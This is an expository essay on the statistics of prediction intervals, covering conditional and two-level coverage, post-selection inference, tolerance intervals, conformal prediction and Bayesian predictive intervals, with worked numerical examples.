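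Estimation error matters less when the target is the next value itself. With a shock variance of 1, allowing for estimation error widens the interval only from ±1.96 to about ±1.99. A forecaster who ignored it would still have about 94.7% coverage, averaged over series whose last value is 2. If her estimate of β were two standard errors off, her fitted model's coverage would be about 93.6%.

### Volatility forecasts use the whole sample

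Investors often want to forecast how variable tomorrow's return will be. The popular GARCH model (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) assumes that

tomorrow's variance = w + a·(today's return)² + b·(today's variance).

Today's variance depends in the same way on yesterday's return and variance, as does each earlier day's on the day before. Tomorrow's variance is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of all past squared returns, with weights a, a·b, a·b² and so on.

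In the autoregression, fixing the last value leaves 99 observations random, so the estimate of β still has a distribution, which the economist Peter Phillips approximated in 1979 for normal shocks. A GARCH forecast depends on every return in the sample. Once the forecaster fixes them all, her three estimated parameters are constants and the forecast variance no longer has a distribution. Beutner and colleagues point out that she can still make a meaningful probability statement about tomorrow's squared return, because tomorrow's shock is random, but that statement can't include any uncertainty about the parameters.

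### An imaginary second series, or a cut in the real one

Forecasters usually avoid the problem by assuming two independent series that follow the same model. The forecaster estimates the parameters from one series and applies them to the other, so she can treat the first as random and hold the second fixed. The interval 1.0 ± 0.34 then has a clear meaning, because the method that produced it succeeds for about 95% of estimation series. Beutner and colleagues trace this assumption back at least to Hirotugu Akaike in 1969. Phillips called it "quite unrealistic in practical situations", because a forecaster normally has one series and uses it for both purposes. Many resampling methods have the same inconsistency, because they hold recent values fixed while redrawing the data that contain them.

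Beutner and colleagues split the real series instead of using an imaginary one. The forecaster estimates the parameters from the early part, leaves a gap, and holds only the late part fixed. With 100 observations, she could estimate β from the first 90 and hold the last one fixed. If β is 0.5, observations ten steps apart have a correlation of 0.5^10, or about 0.001, so fixing the last value gives her almost no information about the first 90. Using fewer observations makes the estimate slightly less precise. If the estimate were again 0.5, the half-width would be 0.36 instead of 0.34.

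The same approach works for GARCH models because distant returns matter little. If b is 0.9, the latest 50 returns carry 99.5% of the weight. The forecaster can hold these fixed, replace all earlier returns in the formula with constants, and estimate the parameters from data before the cut.

As the series grows, the estimation part must take up almost all of it, the part held fixed must become long enough to contain nearly everything the forecast depends on, and the dependence between the two parts must fade. Under these conditions, Beutner and colleagues prove that the coverage of the split-sample interval, given the late part, approaches its stated level. They also prove that the centres and rescaled lengths of the usual and split-sample intervals agree in the limit. They argue that in a long series the usual interval is therefore almost the same as one with a coherent interpretation. They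 don't recommend that forecasters actually split their data.

The theorem about the centres establishes only that the distance between them goes to zero. The intervals also shrink to nothing, so the centres could still be far apart relative to the width. In the autoregression, the ratio of the distance to the half-width also falls to zero as the estimation part approaches the full length. With 90 of 100 observations used for estimation, the centres typically differ by about 0.06, against a half-width of 0.34.

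The result offers little guidance for short series. Phillips found that stopping the estimation sample early involves a trade-off even in the autoregression with normal shocks, and the best place to stop is unclear. The problem is worse in persistent series, because the correlation between observations fades slowly. If β were 0.95, observations ten steps apart would have a correlation of 60%, and reducing it to 0.1% would take a gap of 135 observations, more than the series contains. The theory excludes random walks, and Beutner and colleagues advise caution with the usual intervals for very persistent series. Crump (2008) studies inference given the final observation when the coefficient is close to 1, a case that needs separate treatment.

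### Kabaila's relevance property

Kabaila (1999) argues in *The Relevance Property For Prediction Intervals* that a prediction interval should relate to what actually happened during the period of data collection, "as opposed to what might have happened". On this view, a forecaster who holds no data fixed and asks only for average coverage over all possible series gets a less useful interval.

The autoregression shows how much this matters. Suppose again that β is 0.5, the shocks have variance 1 and there are 100 observations. A forecaster who wants 95% average coverage for the mean of the next value could attach the same margin of 0.218 to every forecast. Treating the estimate and the last value as independent, which is nearly right here, gives these figures:

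| Last value | Half-width of the usual interval | Coverage of the usual interval | Coverage with a constant margin of 0.218 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 95% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 95% | 60% |

An error in β matters more when the last value is far from zero, because the forecast multiplies the two. The constant margin is the same for every last value, so it is too narrow for the 8% of series that end at least 2 away from zero. The usual half-width is also smaller on average, at 0.156. So the forecaster, unlike the laboratory in Cox's example, can get the right conditional coverage without longer intervals on average.

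Cox's rule about ancillary statistics does not call for conditioning on the last value, because the distribution of the last value depends on β. Kabaila instead bases the argument for conditioning on the purpose of a forecast. Kabaila and He (2004), in *The adjustment of prediction intervals to account for errors in parameter estimation*, compare two ways of allowing for estimation error, one aimed at average coverage and the other at coverage given the last observations. They judge each by the mean squared difference between a conditional coverage probability and the target. For the first-order autoregression with normal shocks, they find that the adjustment aimed at coverage given the last observation does better.

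In an autoregression with known β, the last value contains all the information in the past about the next value, so it is natural for the forecaster to hold that value fixed and average over the rest of the sample. With GARCH, the only comparable choice is to hold the whole sample fixed, and the forecaster has to decide how much of it to ignore.

### When the data choose the model

The estate agent may use her sales to choose which features go into the model. Suppose she wants to know the effect of floor area on price and keeps the building's age in the model only if its estimated coefficient is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, Leeb and Pötscher (2006) consider the distribution of the estimate of interest across the samples that lead to the same model. They note that one can argue that these samples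 are the relevant repetitions once the analyst knows which model she has selected.

That distribution depends on the unknown effect of age. If age has no effect, the agent keeps it only when its estimated coefficient is large by chance. Because floor area and age are correlated, the errors in their estimated coefficients are correlated too, and the floor-area estimates from the samples in which she keeps age can have a distribution with two peaks. If age has a strong effect, she keeps it in almost every sample, and the floor-area estimate follows the ordinary bell curve. To know which distribution applies, she must know whether the effect of age is exactly zero or merely small.

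With enough data, an analyst can tell any particular non-zero effect from zero, but at every sample size she can't reliably detect some effects of the same order as the standard error. Leeb and Pötscher prove that consistent estimators of the conditional distribution exist, but that none is uniformly consistent. For each fixed set of true coefficients, the estimated distribution eventually becomes accurate, but no sample size is large enough for all possible values of the coefficients. The failures occur even within a region around zero that shrinks like 1/√n.

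With one doubtful feature and a cut-off of 1.96, the theorem implies that, for some coefficients in that region, a consistent estimator of the distribution will be wrong by at least some fixed amount in at least 5% of large samples. The 5% is the chance that the test keeps an irrelevant feature. Among only the samples that lead to the same model, the corresponding bounds are as high as 50% or even 100%, depending on the case.

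The result also holds for linear predictors and for many other selection rules, including Akaike's information criterion. No resampling method can avoid it. The main exception is when the doubtful feature is uncorrelated with the features of interest. In that case, selection has no effect on the estimate in large samples. Leeb and Pötscher's companion paper, *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007), reaches a similar conclusion for the distribution over all samples. The agent therefore can't trust an interval based on an estimate of the distribution. But valid intervals after selection may still exist, because some methods don't need such an estimate.

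### Intervals that condition on the selection

Suppose the agent estimates how much a balcony adds to the price, with a standard error of £1,000, and reports the result only if the estimate exceeds £1,960. The usual 95% interval extends £1,960 on either side of the estimate. Among the samples in which she reports a result, the interval covers the true effect 97% of the time if the effect is £3,000 and 85% if it is £1,000. If the effect is zero, the interval never covers it, because every interval she reports lies above zero.

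She can correct for this by comparing her estimate only with other estimates above £1,960. A possible effect stays in the interval if her estimate would not be unusually high or low among the estimates that this effect would produce above the threshold. The resulting interval has exactly 95% coverage given that she reports it, whatever the true effect is, but it can be extremely long:

| Estimate | Usual 95% interval | 95% interval given the selection |
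| --- | --- | --- |
| £2,000 | £40 to £3,960 | −£90,000 to £2,250 |
| £2,100 | £140 to £4,060 | −£24,300 to £3,360 |
| £3,000 | £1,040 to £4,960 | −£800 to £4,940 |
| £4,000 | £2,040 to £5,960 | £1,650 to £5,960 |

An effect of −£50,000 would almost never produce an estimate above £1,960, but if it did, the estimate would be only slightly above that figure. An estimate of £2,000 therefore can't rule out an effect of −£50,000.

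The polyhedral method, which Jason Lee and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives confidence intervals for models chosen by the Lasso, a form of least squares with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, show that these intervals have infinite expected length whenever the selection limits the estimate on at least one side. This is always the case for an interval that conditions on the chosen features and the signs of their coefficients. If the interval conditions only on the chosen features, its expected length is still typically infinite, except when the Lasso keeps almost all of the features or almost none.

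Most of the intervals may still be of reasonable length. But when the expected length is infinite, the 99.9th percentile of the lengths is roughly ten times the 99th. This makes the method hard to rely on for a single analysis, even though its coverage is exact.

The agent can limit the interval's length by using less information to select the model. In data carving, she selects the model with a fraction f of the records, then uses all of them for the interval while conditioning on the selection. For normal data, Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020), in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals*, prove that the interval is always less than 1/√(1 − f) times as long as one without selection. If she selects with half the data, it is at most 41% longer, and if she selects with 90%, it can be up to about 3.2 times as long. Sample splitting, which uses only the remaining records for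 the interval, always lengthens it by the full factor, so carving gives shorter intervals with the same coverage. Adding random noise to the data before selecting the model also limits the length, but both approaches make the choice of model less accurate.

Readers of published research often have only the p-values. If a journal publishes a result only when p is at most 5%, and there is no effect, a published p-value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5%. To keep the error rate among published results at 5%, a reader should therefore require p to be at most 0.25%. Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, randomly split each p-value into two parts that are independent when there is no effect, so an analyst can select with one and test with the other. When the split is equal, one part is the square root of p, the other is that square root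 multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides which part the analyst uses for selection. Perry and Witten also construct confidence intervals with the right coverage given the selection.

### Covering every model at once

The agent can avoid conditioning on the selection by making her intervals wide enough for any model she might choose. *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors* (Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher, 2019) extends a 2013 proposal of this kind from coefficients to predictions. For each candidate model, it considers the size of the prediction's error divided by its standard error. It then finds a number K such that, with 95% probability, no model's ratio exceeds K. An interval extending K standard errors on each side of the chosen model's prediction has at least 95% coverage however the agent picks the model, even if she picks the one whose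 prediction she likes best.

With ten features, there are 1,023 models that use at least one. If the noise variance is known, K is then at most about 4.1, so the intervals are at most about twice as long as the usual ones. In simulations, Bachoc and colleagues found cases where such intervals were shorter than those of the polyhedral method.

The two approaches protect against different errors. If the balcony is the only candidate feature, K is 1.96 and the simultaneous interval is the usual one. When the true effect is zero, the agent reports an interval in only 2.5% of samples, but every interval she reports misses zero. The simultaneous guarantee still holds because samples with no reported interval count as successes. A reader who sees only the reported intervals would need the guarantee conditional on the selection.

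The intervals also have an unusual target, the best prediction that the selected features allow, which changes with the selection. Bachoc and colleagues warn against confusing this target with a new outcome. Computing K requires the new case's values for all the features, including those the model leaves out. If the selected model omits an invasive test, a doctor would still have to perform it or accept a somewhat wider interval that allows for every possible result.

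*Conditional predictive inference post model selection* (Leeb, 2009) considers regression with randomly drawn inputs and limits only the number and complexity of the candidate models. It shows that, with high probability, the coverage of a certain prediction interval given the training data is close to its stated level. The interval is also nearly as short as it would be if the best candidate were known in advance. This is compatible with the impossibility result because a prediction interval needs only a good estimate of how large the selected model's errors will be on new cases.

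A rough calculation suggests why the number of candidates matters only moderately. Suppose the agent has 1,000 equally good models with normal errors and independent estimates of their error variance, and picks the one with the smallest estimate. That estimate will be too low, so her intervals will be too narrow. Ignoring errors in the coefficients, a nominal 95% interval would cover about 87% of new cases if she had 100 more records than coefficients, and about 94.5% if the difference were 10,000.

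## Guarantees with two probabilities: tolerance intervals and held-out calibration

Leeb's result on selected models involves two probabilities: the fitted model's coverage, and the high probability, over the training data, that this coverage is close to its stated level. Statisticians have worked with statements of this form since the 1940s, and for some methods they can calculate both probabilities exactly at any sample size.

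A two-level guarantee has the form

P( cov(D) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The coverage cov(D) is a probability over new cases, and the outer probability is over the data. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of possible data sets lead to a fitted model whose prediction sets cover at least 90% of new cases. Statisticians call such prediction sets tolerance intervals or tolerance regions. Machine learning researchers call them "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "approximately correct" refers to the 90% and "probably" to the 95%.

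*Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution* (Proschan, US National Bureau of Standards, 1952) compares this guarantee with the averaged one. An engineer measures the voltages of 30 batteries and finds a mean of 7.52 and a standard deviation of 0.90. If voltages are normally distributed, intervals that extend 2.08 sample standard deviations on either side of the sample mean contain 95% of all battery voltages on average over samples. For this sample, the interval is 5.65 to 9.39 volts. But such intervals contain at least 95% of the voltages in only about 60% of samples. To be 95% confident that the interval contains at least 95% of the voltages, the engineer needs about 2.55 standard deviations on either side, or 5.23 to 9.81 volts.

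A 50% interval for the mean of a second sample contains that mean for half of all pairs of first and second samples. Proschan also warned against the still common misreading that the interval computed from one first sample will contain the means of half of a long series of second samples.

### Wilks's sample sizes

Bian and Barber trace the two-level guarantee to Samuel Wilks in 1941 and Abraham Wald in 1943. Wilks did not need to assume a normal distribution. Suppose the estate agent ignores the features of the flats and wants a limit that at least 90% of future prices will stay below. She uses the highest price among n past sales. This limit is too low only if all n sales came from the cheapest 90% of the market, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. Her confidence is therefore

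1 − 0.9ⁿ.

With 28 sales this is 94.8%, and with 29 it is 95.3%, so she needs 29.

If she wants a lower limit as well, she can use the interval from the lowest price to the highest. Replace each price by its percentile in the market. The n percentiles divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and any two of these gaps have the same joint distribution as any other two. The interval leaves out the gap at each end. Its coverage therefore has the same distribution as if it left out the top two gaps, in which case it would end at the second-highest sale. That sale lies below the 90th percentile when at most one of the n sales comes from the dearest 10% of the market, which has probability

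0.9ⁿ + n · 0.1 · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

This is 5.2% for 45 sales and 4.8% for 46, so the interval needs 46. The same formulas give the other sample sizes:

| Share of future cases to cover | Upper limit only, 95% confidence | Both limits, 95% confidence | Upper limit only, 99% confidence | Both limits, 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 44 | 64 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 90 | 130 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 459 | 662 |

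An averaged guarantee needs far less data. The highest of nine sale prices exceeds a future price with probability 9/10, so nine sales are enough for 90% average coverage. But the chance that the highest of the nine exceeds at least 90% of future prices is only 61%.

Wald extended the method to several measurements at once, and John Tukey extended it to regions of other shapes in 1947, according to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. For a region in price and floor area, the agent could take the lowest and highest prices as limits, set those two sales aside, and then take the smallest and largest floor areas among the rest. This leaves out four blocks of the market instead of two, so she needs 76 sales for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. At that coverage and confidence, the number of blocks left out determines how many sales she needs, whatever the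 relationship between price and floor area.

### Why held-out errors behave like Wilks's sample

A price range that ignores a flat's features is too wide to be useful. Split conformal prediction reduces each calibration sale to a single number, the prediction rule's error, and uses one of the largest errors as an upper limit on future errors. This is a one-sided Wilks tolerance limit, applied to errors instead of prices.

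Wilks's calculation requires independent draws. Once the agent has trained her rule on separate sales, the rule is a fixed function, so each calibration error depends only on its own sale. Because the sales are independent of one another, the errors are independent draws from the distribution of errors that this rule will make on future flats. Before the rule is trained, the errors are not independent, because a bad rule would make all of them large together.

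Suppose the threshold is the k-th smallest of m calibration errors, so that m − k errors exceed it. The fitted model misses more than a share E of new cases only if at most m − k of the calibration cases belong to the worst share E of the population. Vovk therefore obtains a two-level guarantee of coverage 1 − E whenever

P( Bin(m, E) ≤ m − k ) ≤ δ,

where Bin(m, E) is the number of successes in m independent trials with success probability E. For continuous errors the condition is exact, and it is the Beta law in another form.

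Vovk also gives a formula that needs no binomial calculation. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share can stray from its expected value. If the threshold is so low that the model misses more than α + γ of new cases, the share of calibration cases from the worst α + γ of the population must have fallen short of its expected value by at least γ. This has probability at most exp(−2mγ²). Setting that equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

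1 − cov(D) ≤ α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With 1,000 calibration points and δ = 5%, the square-root term is 3.9 percentage points, so a model with a 90% target might cover only 86.1% of new cases. Under the exact binomial condition, coverage might fall only 1.6 points below the target, to 88.4%.

The formula is loose because Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that misses are rare. The count of a rare event varies less than the count of an event that happens half the time. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, derives a bound that takes this into account, and Vovk mentions a similar one in a remark. The extra misses that each result allows, in percentage points, again for 1,000 calibration points and δ = 5%, are as follows:

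| Result | Target of 90% | Target of 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding bound | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Vovk's bound for rare misses | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Duchi's bound | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Exact binomial condition | 1.6 | 0.6 |

For a 99% target, the Hoeffding bound allows nearly five times as many misses as the user wanted. A computer can solve the binomial condition immediately, so a user with a particular data set has no reason to rely on the formulas. The formulas are useful in proofs and for seeing how the error shrinks with more data.

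### Lowering α to meet the target itself

A user who wants at least 90% coverage, not 90% minus an allowance, has to choose a higher threshold. With the Hoeffding bound, she runs split conformal prediction with

α′ = α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

in place of α. For 1,000 calibration points this means 6.1% instead of 10%, and the threshold moves from the 901st smallest error to the 940th. With the binomial condition, she looks for the smallest k that satisfies it at E = 10%, which is 916. The actual chance that the 940th error gives less than 90% coverage is about four in a million, so a user who relied on the formula to keep this chance below 5% would be far more cautious than she intended.

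The difference matters most for small calibration sets. The Hoeffding recipe needs at least 150 points for a 90% target and 600 for a 95% target, because α′ is negative with fewer. The binomial condition needs 29 and 59 points for the same targets, which are Wilks's sample sizes.

The estate agent has 99 calibration sales and a 95% target. To be 95% confident of reaching it, she must use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If the errors are roughly normal, this makes her intervals about a fifth wider. The next table shows the effect of requiring 95% confidence for a 90% target. Its last column assumes normal errors and compares the margin that gives the listed average coverage with the margin that gives exactly 90%.

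| Calibration points | Error used as threshold | Average coverage | Extra width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 29th smallest | 96.7% | 29% |
| 50 | 49th smallest | 96.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 96th smallest | 95.0% | 19% |
| 200 | 188th smallest | 93.5% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 916th smallest | 91.5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 9,050th smallest | 90.5% | 1.5% |

A hospital with 50 labelled images would use the 49th score instead of the 46th. This would lower the chance of coverage below 90% from 43% to 3.4%, but make its lists of possible tissue types longer.

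The third column of the table shows that a user who asks for 91.5% average coverage from 1,000 calibration points gets the same intervals as one who asks for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. In split conformal prediction, both guarantees describe the same threshold. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* gives formulas for converting each into the other. For other methods, a two-level guarantee implies average coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is 85.5% here, because in the worst case the intervals cover exactly 90% of outcomes for 95% of data sets and none for the other 5%.

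The two-level form is easier to use when the agent chooses among models. Suppose she trains 20 prediction rules, calibrates each on the same 1,000 sales, and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. Its intervals may be narrowest because its calibration errors happened to be too small, so its average coverage can fall below the stated level. But if each rule has at most a 0.25% chance of covering less than 90%, there is at least a 95% chance that all 20 cover at least 90%, including the one she keeps, however she chooses it. She can meet the 0.25% limit by using the 927th smallest error for each rule instead of the 916th.

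The same idea applies to losses other than a miss, such as the number of true labels that a prediction set leaves out. With probability 1 − δ, the general procedures keep the expected loss on new cases below a limit. When the loss is whether the set misses, one of them, upper confidence bound calibration, produces the same sets as split conformal prediction with a two-level threshold.

### Using every record for both purposes

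Setting aside sales for calibration leaves the agent with fewer for training. How much this increases her prediction error depends on the rule. For least squares with normally distributed inputs, training on 101 sales instead of 200 makes the typical prediction error about 3% larger if there are ten coefficients and about 32% larger if there are sixty. She can't avoid this increase by retraining on all 200 sales after calibration, because the calibration errors were calculated using the old rule.

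CV+ avoids setting any record aside permanently. The agent divides her records into K folds of equal size. For each fold, she trains a rule on the other folds and computes its errors on the fold she left out. She then combines the rules and errors as in the jackknife+. Bian and Barber prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

1 − cov(D) ≤ 2α + √( 2·ln(K/δ) / r ),

where r is the number of records in a fold.

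The proof applies the argument for split conformal prediction to each fold. The rule for a fold does not depend on that fold's records, so its errors on those records are independent once the rule is fixed. For a proposed price, each fold gives a p-value, the share of its errors at least as large as the one this price would imply. The CV+ interval includes every price whose average p-value over the folds exceeds α. The factor of 2 appears because p-values from different folds can depend on one another in any way, and an average of valid p-values can fall below α with probability up to 2α.

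The guarantee is very weak in the ridge regression simulation by Bian and Barber, who ran CV+ with 20 folds of 25 records and a 90% target. For δ = 5%, the bound allows a miss rate of 20% plus 69%, so it guarantees coverage of only about 11%. Actual coverage was close to 90% or higher at every number of features, including 475, where the rules are least stable because there are as many features as training records.

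Fewer folds improve the bound, but not enough for small data sets. With five folds, reducing the square-root term to five percentage points takes about 18,400 records, and the guaranteed coverage is still only 75%. Split conformal prediction needs 600 calibration points for a Hoeffding term of the same size and has no factor of two. Users of CV+ with a few hundred records rely on its performance in experiments, or on an assumption of stability, rather than on this theorem.

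### Groups of inputs, for one calibration set

The agent can calibrate separately in each of five districts, although no method can guarantee coverage at every input. With 200 calibration sales per district, a 90% target and δ = 1% per district, the binomial condition gives coverage of at least 84.6% in all five districts at once, with 95% confidence.

Separate calibration is awkward when groups overlap, as districts, age bands and size classes do. Duchi analyses a method that earlier researchers had proposed for this case. The threshold is a sum of terms, one for each group the flat belongs to. The agent fits these terms to the calibration errors by quantile regression. For a 90% target, the regression penalises each pound by which a threshold falls below an error nine times as heavily as each pound by which it lies above one. At the best fit, about a tenth of the errors in every group exceed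 the threshold.

This balance holds for the calibration sales, and the question is whether it carries over to future flats. With d groups there are only d terms to fit, so if d is small compared with the number of calibration sales, the fit can't follow the accidents of the calibration set very closely. Duchi proves that with high probability the extra misses in every group are at most of the order of

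√( α·d·ln m / (p·m) ),

where p is the group's share of the population, so that p·m is roughly the number of calibration sales in it. He also shows that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

These results show how the error depends on the number and size of the groups, but they don't provide usable numbers. The bound with this rate contains an unspecified constant. An earlier bound in the same paper, for groups that don't overlap, has explicit constants, but with five equally common districts it requires about 17 million calibration sales to limit the extra misses to five percentage points with 95% confidence. An agent whose groups don't overlap should calibrate each group separately and use the binomial condition.

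A competing method by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès gives exactly 90% coverage in each group, but only on average over calibration sets. Duchi notes that it also seems to cover better in experiments, though it requires more computation for each new case.

### Reducing the spread with outside information

Calibration data are often expensive because someone has to determine the outcomes. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts from other sources to reduce the variation between calibration sets. If a lender knows that 30% of all borrowers have low credit scores, but only 25% of those in its calibration set do, it can give the low-score borrowers more weight when it sets the threshold.

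The benefit depends on how closely the known fact is related to misses. Suppose half of all flats are old, and the 90% threshold covers 80% of old flats and every new one. Knowing the exact share of old flats reduces the variance of coverage in large samples by only 11%. If the agent instead knew the average absolute error of her rule over the whole market, and the errors were normally distributed, the variance would fall by about half, as it would if she doubled the calibration set. She would rarely know that average, though an external validation study might give her a good estimate.

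The drawback is that the simple ranking argument no longer applies, because the weights depend on the calibration data. The finite-sample guarantee on average coverage then holds only up to an error of order 1/√m, whereas the average coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction is never below its target.

### When new cases differ from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The probability δ accounts for bad luck in drawing the calibration set but not for a change in the market. Suppose the agent used the 916th of 1,000 errors, which gives 91.5% coverage on average. If her errors are normally distributed and become 20% larger next year, coverage will fall to about 85%, a drop much larger than the allowance for chance.

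Covariate shift is easier to handle. The mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same, as when more large flats come on the market but prices for each type of flat don't change. If the agent knows how much more or less common each type has become, she can weight the calibration errors by that change and restore the average guarantee.

The weighting makes the coverage of the fitted model less predictable, because a few calibration cases with large weights can determine the threshold. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, show this on four public data sets, where coverage varied more between training sets with weighting than without it. Let B be the largest factor by which any type of case has become more common. Their bound on the extra misses for split conformal prediction includes the term

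B · √( 2·ln(4/δ) / m ).

If some types of flat have become five times as common, the user needs 25 times as many calibration sales to keep this term the same size. The bound also assumes that she knows the weights exactly. In practice she would have to estimate them, which adds an error the bound does not include.

### Is δ only another average?

The objection to averages also applies to a two-level guarantee. As with Neyman's interval from 1 to 2, the agent's statement about her fitted model is either true or false, and the 95% refers to all the calibration sets she might have drawn. If she added a third probability, the objection would apply to that one instead.

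The all-or-nothing method fails on only 5% of data sets, so it satisfies a two-level guarantee with δ = 5% for every α. The guarantee limits how often the fitted model falls short, but not how far.

For split conformal prediction, the binomial condition answers this part of the objection because it holds for all pairs of α and δ at once. With the 916th of 1,000 errors as the threshold, the chance of less than 90% coverage is about 5%, but the chance of less than 88% is about one in 6,000. A user whose coverage is below 90% will therefore almost certainly still have at least 88%.

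She can also make δ so small that it hardly matters which data sets it refers to. With 1,000 calibration points, using the 943rd smallest error reduces the chance of less than 90% coverage to below one in a million. If the errors are normal, the intervals are then about 15% wider than ones that cover exactly 90%, compared with 5% at δ = 5%. Statisticians may still disagree about what "one in a million" means for a calibration set that has already been drawn, but the answer would change few users' decisions.

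Two-level guarantees also suit the way people use fitted models. Whether a model meets its target is settled once, when the user draws her data, and the result holds for every later prediction. If the manufacturer calibrates one classifier on 50 images for all 400 hospitals, there is an 11% chance that coverage will be below 85% at all of them. Using the 49th score instead of the 46th reduces this chance to 0.3%. The manufacturer could not have learned of this risk from the average coverage alone.

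Fisher's question about recognisable subsets still applies. The agent quotes the same 95% whatever her calibration errors look like. If for years a tenth of similar models' errors have exceeded £30,000, and her own calibration gives a threshold of £15,000, she has good reason to suspect that her calibration set is one of the unlucky ones. The 95% does not reflect that knowledge, because it has to hold for every distribution, including those that her experience makes implausible.

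## Bayesian probabilities given the observed data

Bayesian statistics lets the agent use what she knows from similar models. She expresses what she thought before seeing the data as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible truths. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data into a posterior distribution π(θ | D), where θ stands for everything unknown. If f(y | θ) is the distribution of a new outcome when θ is known, her prediction for the next case is

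p(y | D) = ∫ f(y | θ) · π(θ | D) dθ.

An interval holding 95% of the posterior predictive distribution contains the next outcome with 95% probability given the observed data, which is the statement most users want.

The share of new cases that a Bayesian's 95% prediction interval covers, cov(D), depends on the unknown parameter θ. It therefore has a probability distribution even after the data are fixed, and the 95% is its posterior mean. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, contrast this probability, which depends on one model and one prior, with average coverage.

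### A prior worth ten draws

The earlier example had ten draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1. With a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every value of μ, the Bayesian prediction interval is m ± 2.056, where m is the sample mean. This is the same as the textbook interval. A Bayesian can also say that, given the observed sample, the interval's coverage exceeds 95% with a probability of about 68%. In sampling theory, the 68% is only the share of possible samples whose intervals have coverage above 95%.

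Now suppose she has reason to expect a mean near 0 and uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.316. This prior carries as much weight as ten further draws that average 0. Her 95% interval becomes m/2 ± 2.008, slightly narrower and pulled halfway towards 0. If nature really drew μ from her prior, the interval would cover 95% of new draws on average. For a fixed true mean, the average coverage over repeated samples is as follows:

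| True mean | Average coverage, 10 draws | Average coverage, 100 draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 94.2% |

More data reduce the harm from a bad prior, but they do not correct a wrong model. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 and the analyst's model says 1, her interval under the flat prior covers 81% of new draws, whether she has observed ten draws or a million. Fong and Holmes (2021) make the general point in *Conformal Bayesian Computation* that Bayesian predictions have the right long-run frequencies when the model is true and may have poor ones when it is not.

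### Rubin's plausible truths

Rubin (2019), in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, calls it "essentially impossible in practice" for Bayesian intervals to be accurate whatever truth generated the data. He proposes the weaker aim of coverage close to 95% mainly under the truths that could plausibly have produced the observed data. To check this, the statistician lists possible truths and simulates data from each. For each one, she records how often her intervals cover the true value and how often the simulated data resemble the observed data.

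Rubin draws three hypothetical interval procedures as faces. The smiling one has about 95% coverage under the plausible truths and much lower coverage under the implausible ones. The frowning one has too little coverage even under the plausible truths. The neutral one is a valid confidence interval in Neyman's sense, with at least 95% coverage under every possible truth, but it covers too often under the plausible ones. Rubin considers it a reasonable competitor at the design stage but inferior to the smiling one once the data are observed, because a shorter interval would have been enough.

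His examples concern intervals for an unknown constant, but the idea also applies to the ten draws. If the sample mean is 0.1, the true means within two standard errors run from about −0.53 to 0.73. The interval m/2 ± 2.008 has at least 93.8% average coverage at each of these means, so its 69% coverage at a mean of 3 hardly matters. If the sample mean is 3, the plausible means run from 2.37 to 3.63, and coverage there is only between 58% and 79%.

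This is a sensible way to decide which failures to worry about. But it does not give a probability for the data in hand, because the coverage under each truth averages over other data sets that could arise under that truth. If the analyst also switches procedures after looking at the data, the coverage of the one she picks no longer describes what she does. She must also decide what counts as plausible. Rubin recalls Neyman telling him in the 1970s that such conditioning was essentially impossible to define correctly.

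### Random weights on the calibration losses

In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) seek a Bayesian statement that requires no choice of prior. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes on an astronaut bound for Mars, who wants a probability for his own spacecraft and would take little comfort from 95% confidence about the average life of an imaginary population of spacecraft.

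Bayesian quadrature is a way of estimating an integral from a few values of a function, with a prior over what the function does in between. Snell and Griffiths apply it to the expected loss on new cases, which equals the area under the curve that gives the loss at each percentile. Suppose software lists the objects in photographs, and the loss for a photograph is the share of its objects missing from the list. On four calibration photographs the losses are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The method then works like this:

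1. Sort the losses and add the largest possible loss at the end, which gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.
2. Imagine each calibration loss at its percentile among all future losses. The four percentiles are unknown, but they divide the range from 0 to 1 into five gaps with widths u₁ to u₅.
3. Within each gap, replace the unknown losses by the loss at its upper end, which they cannot exceed. The expected loss is then at most 0·u₁ + 0·u₂ + 0.25·u₃ + 0.5·u₄ + 1·u₅.
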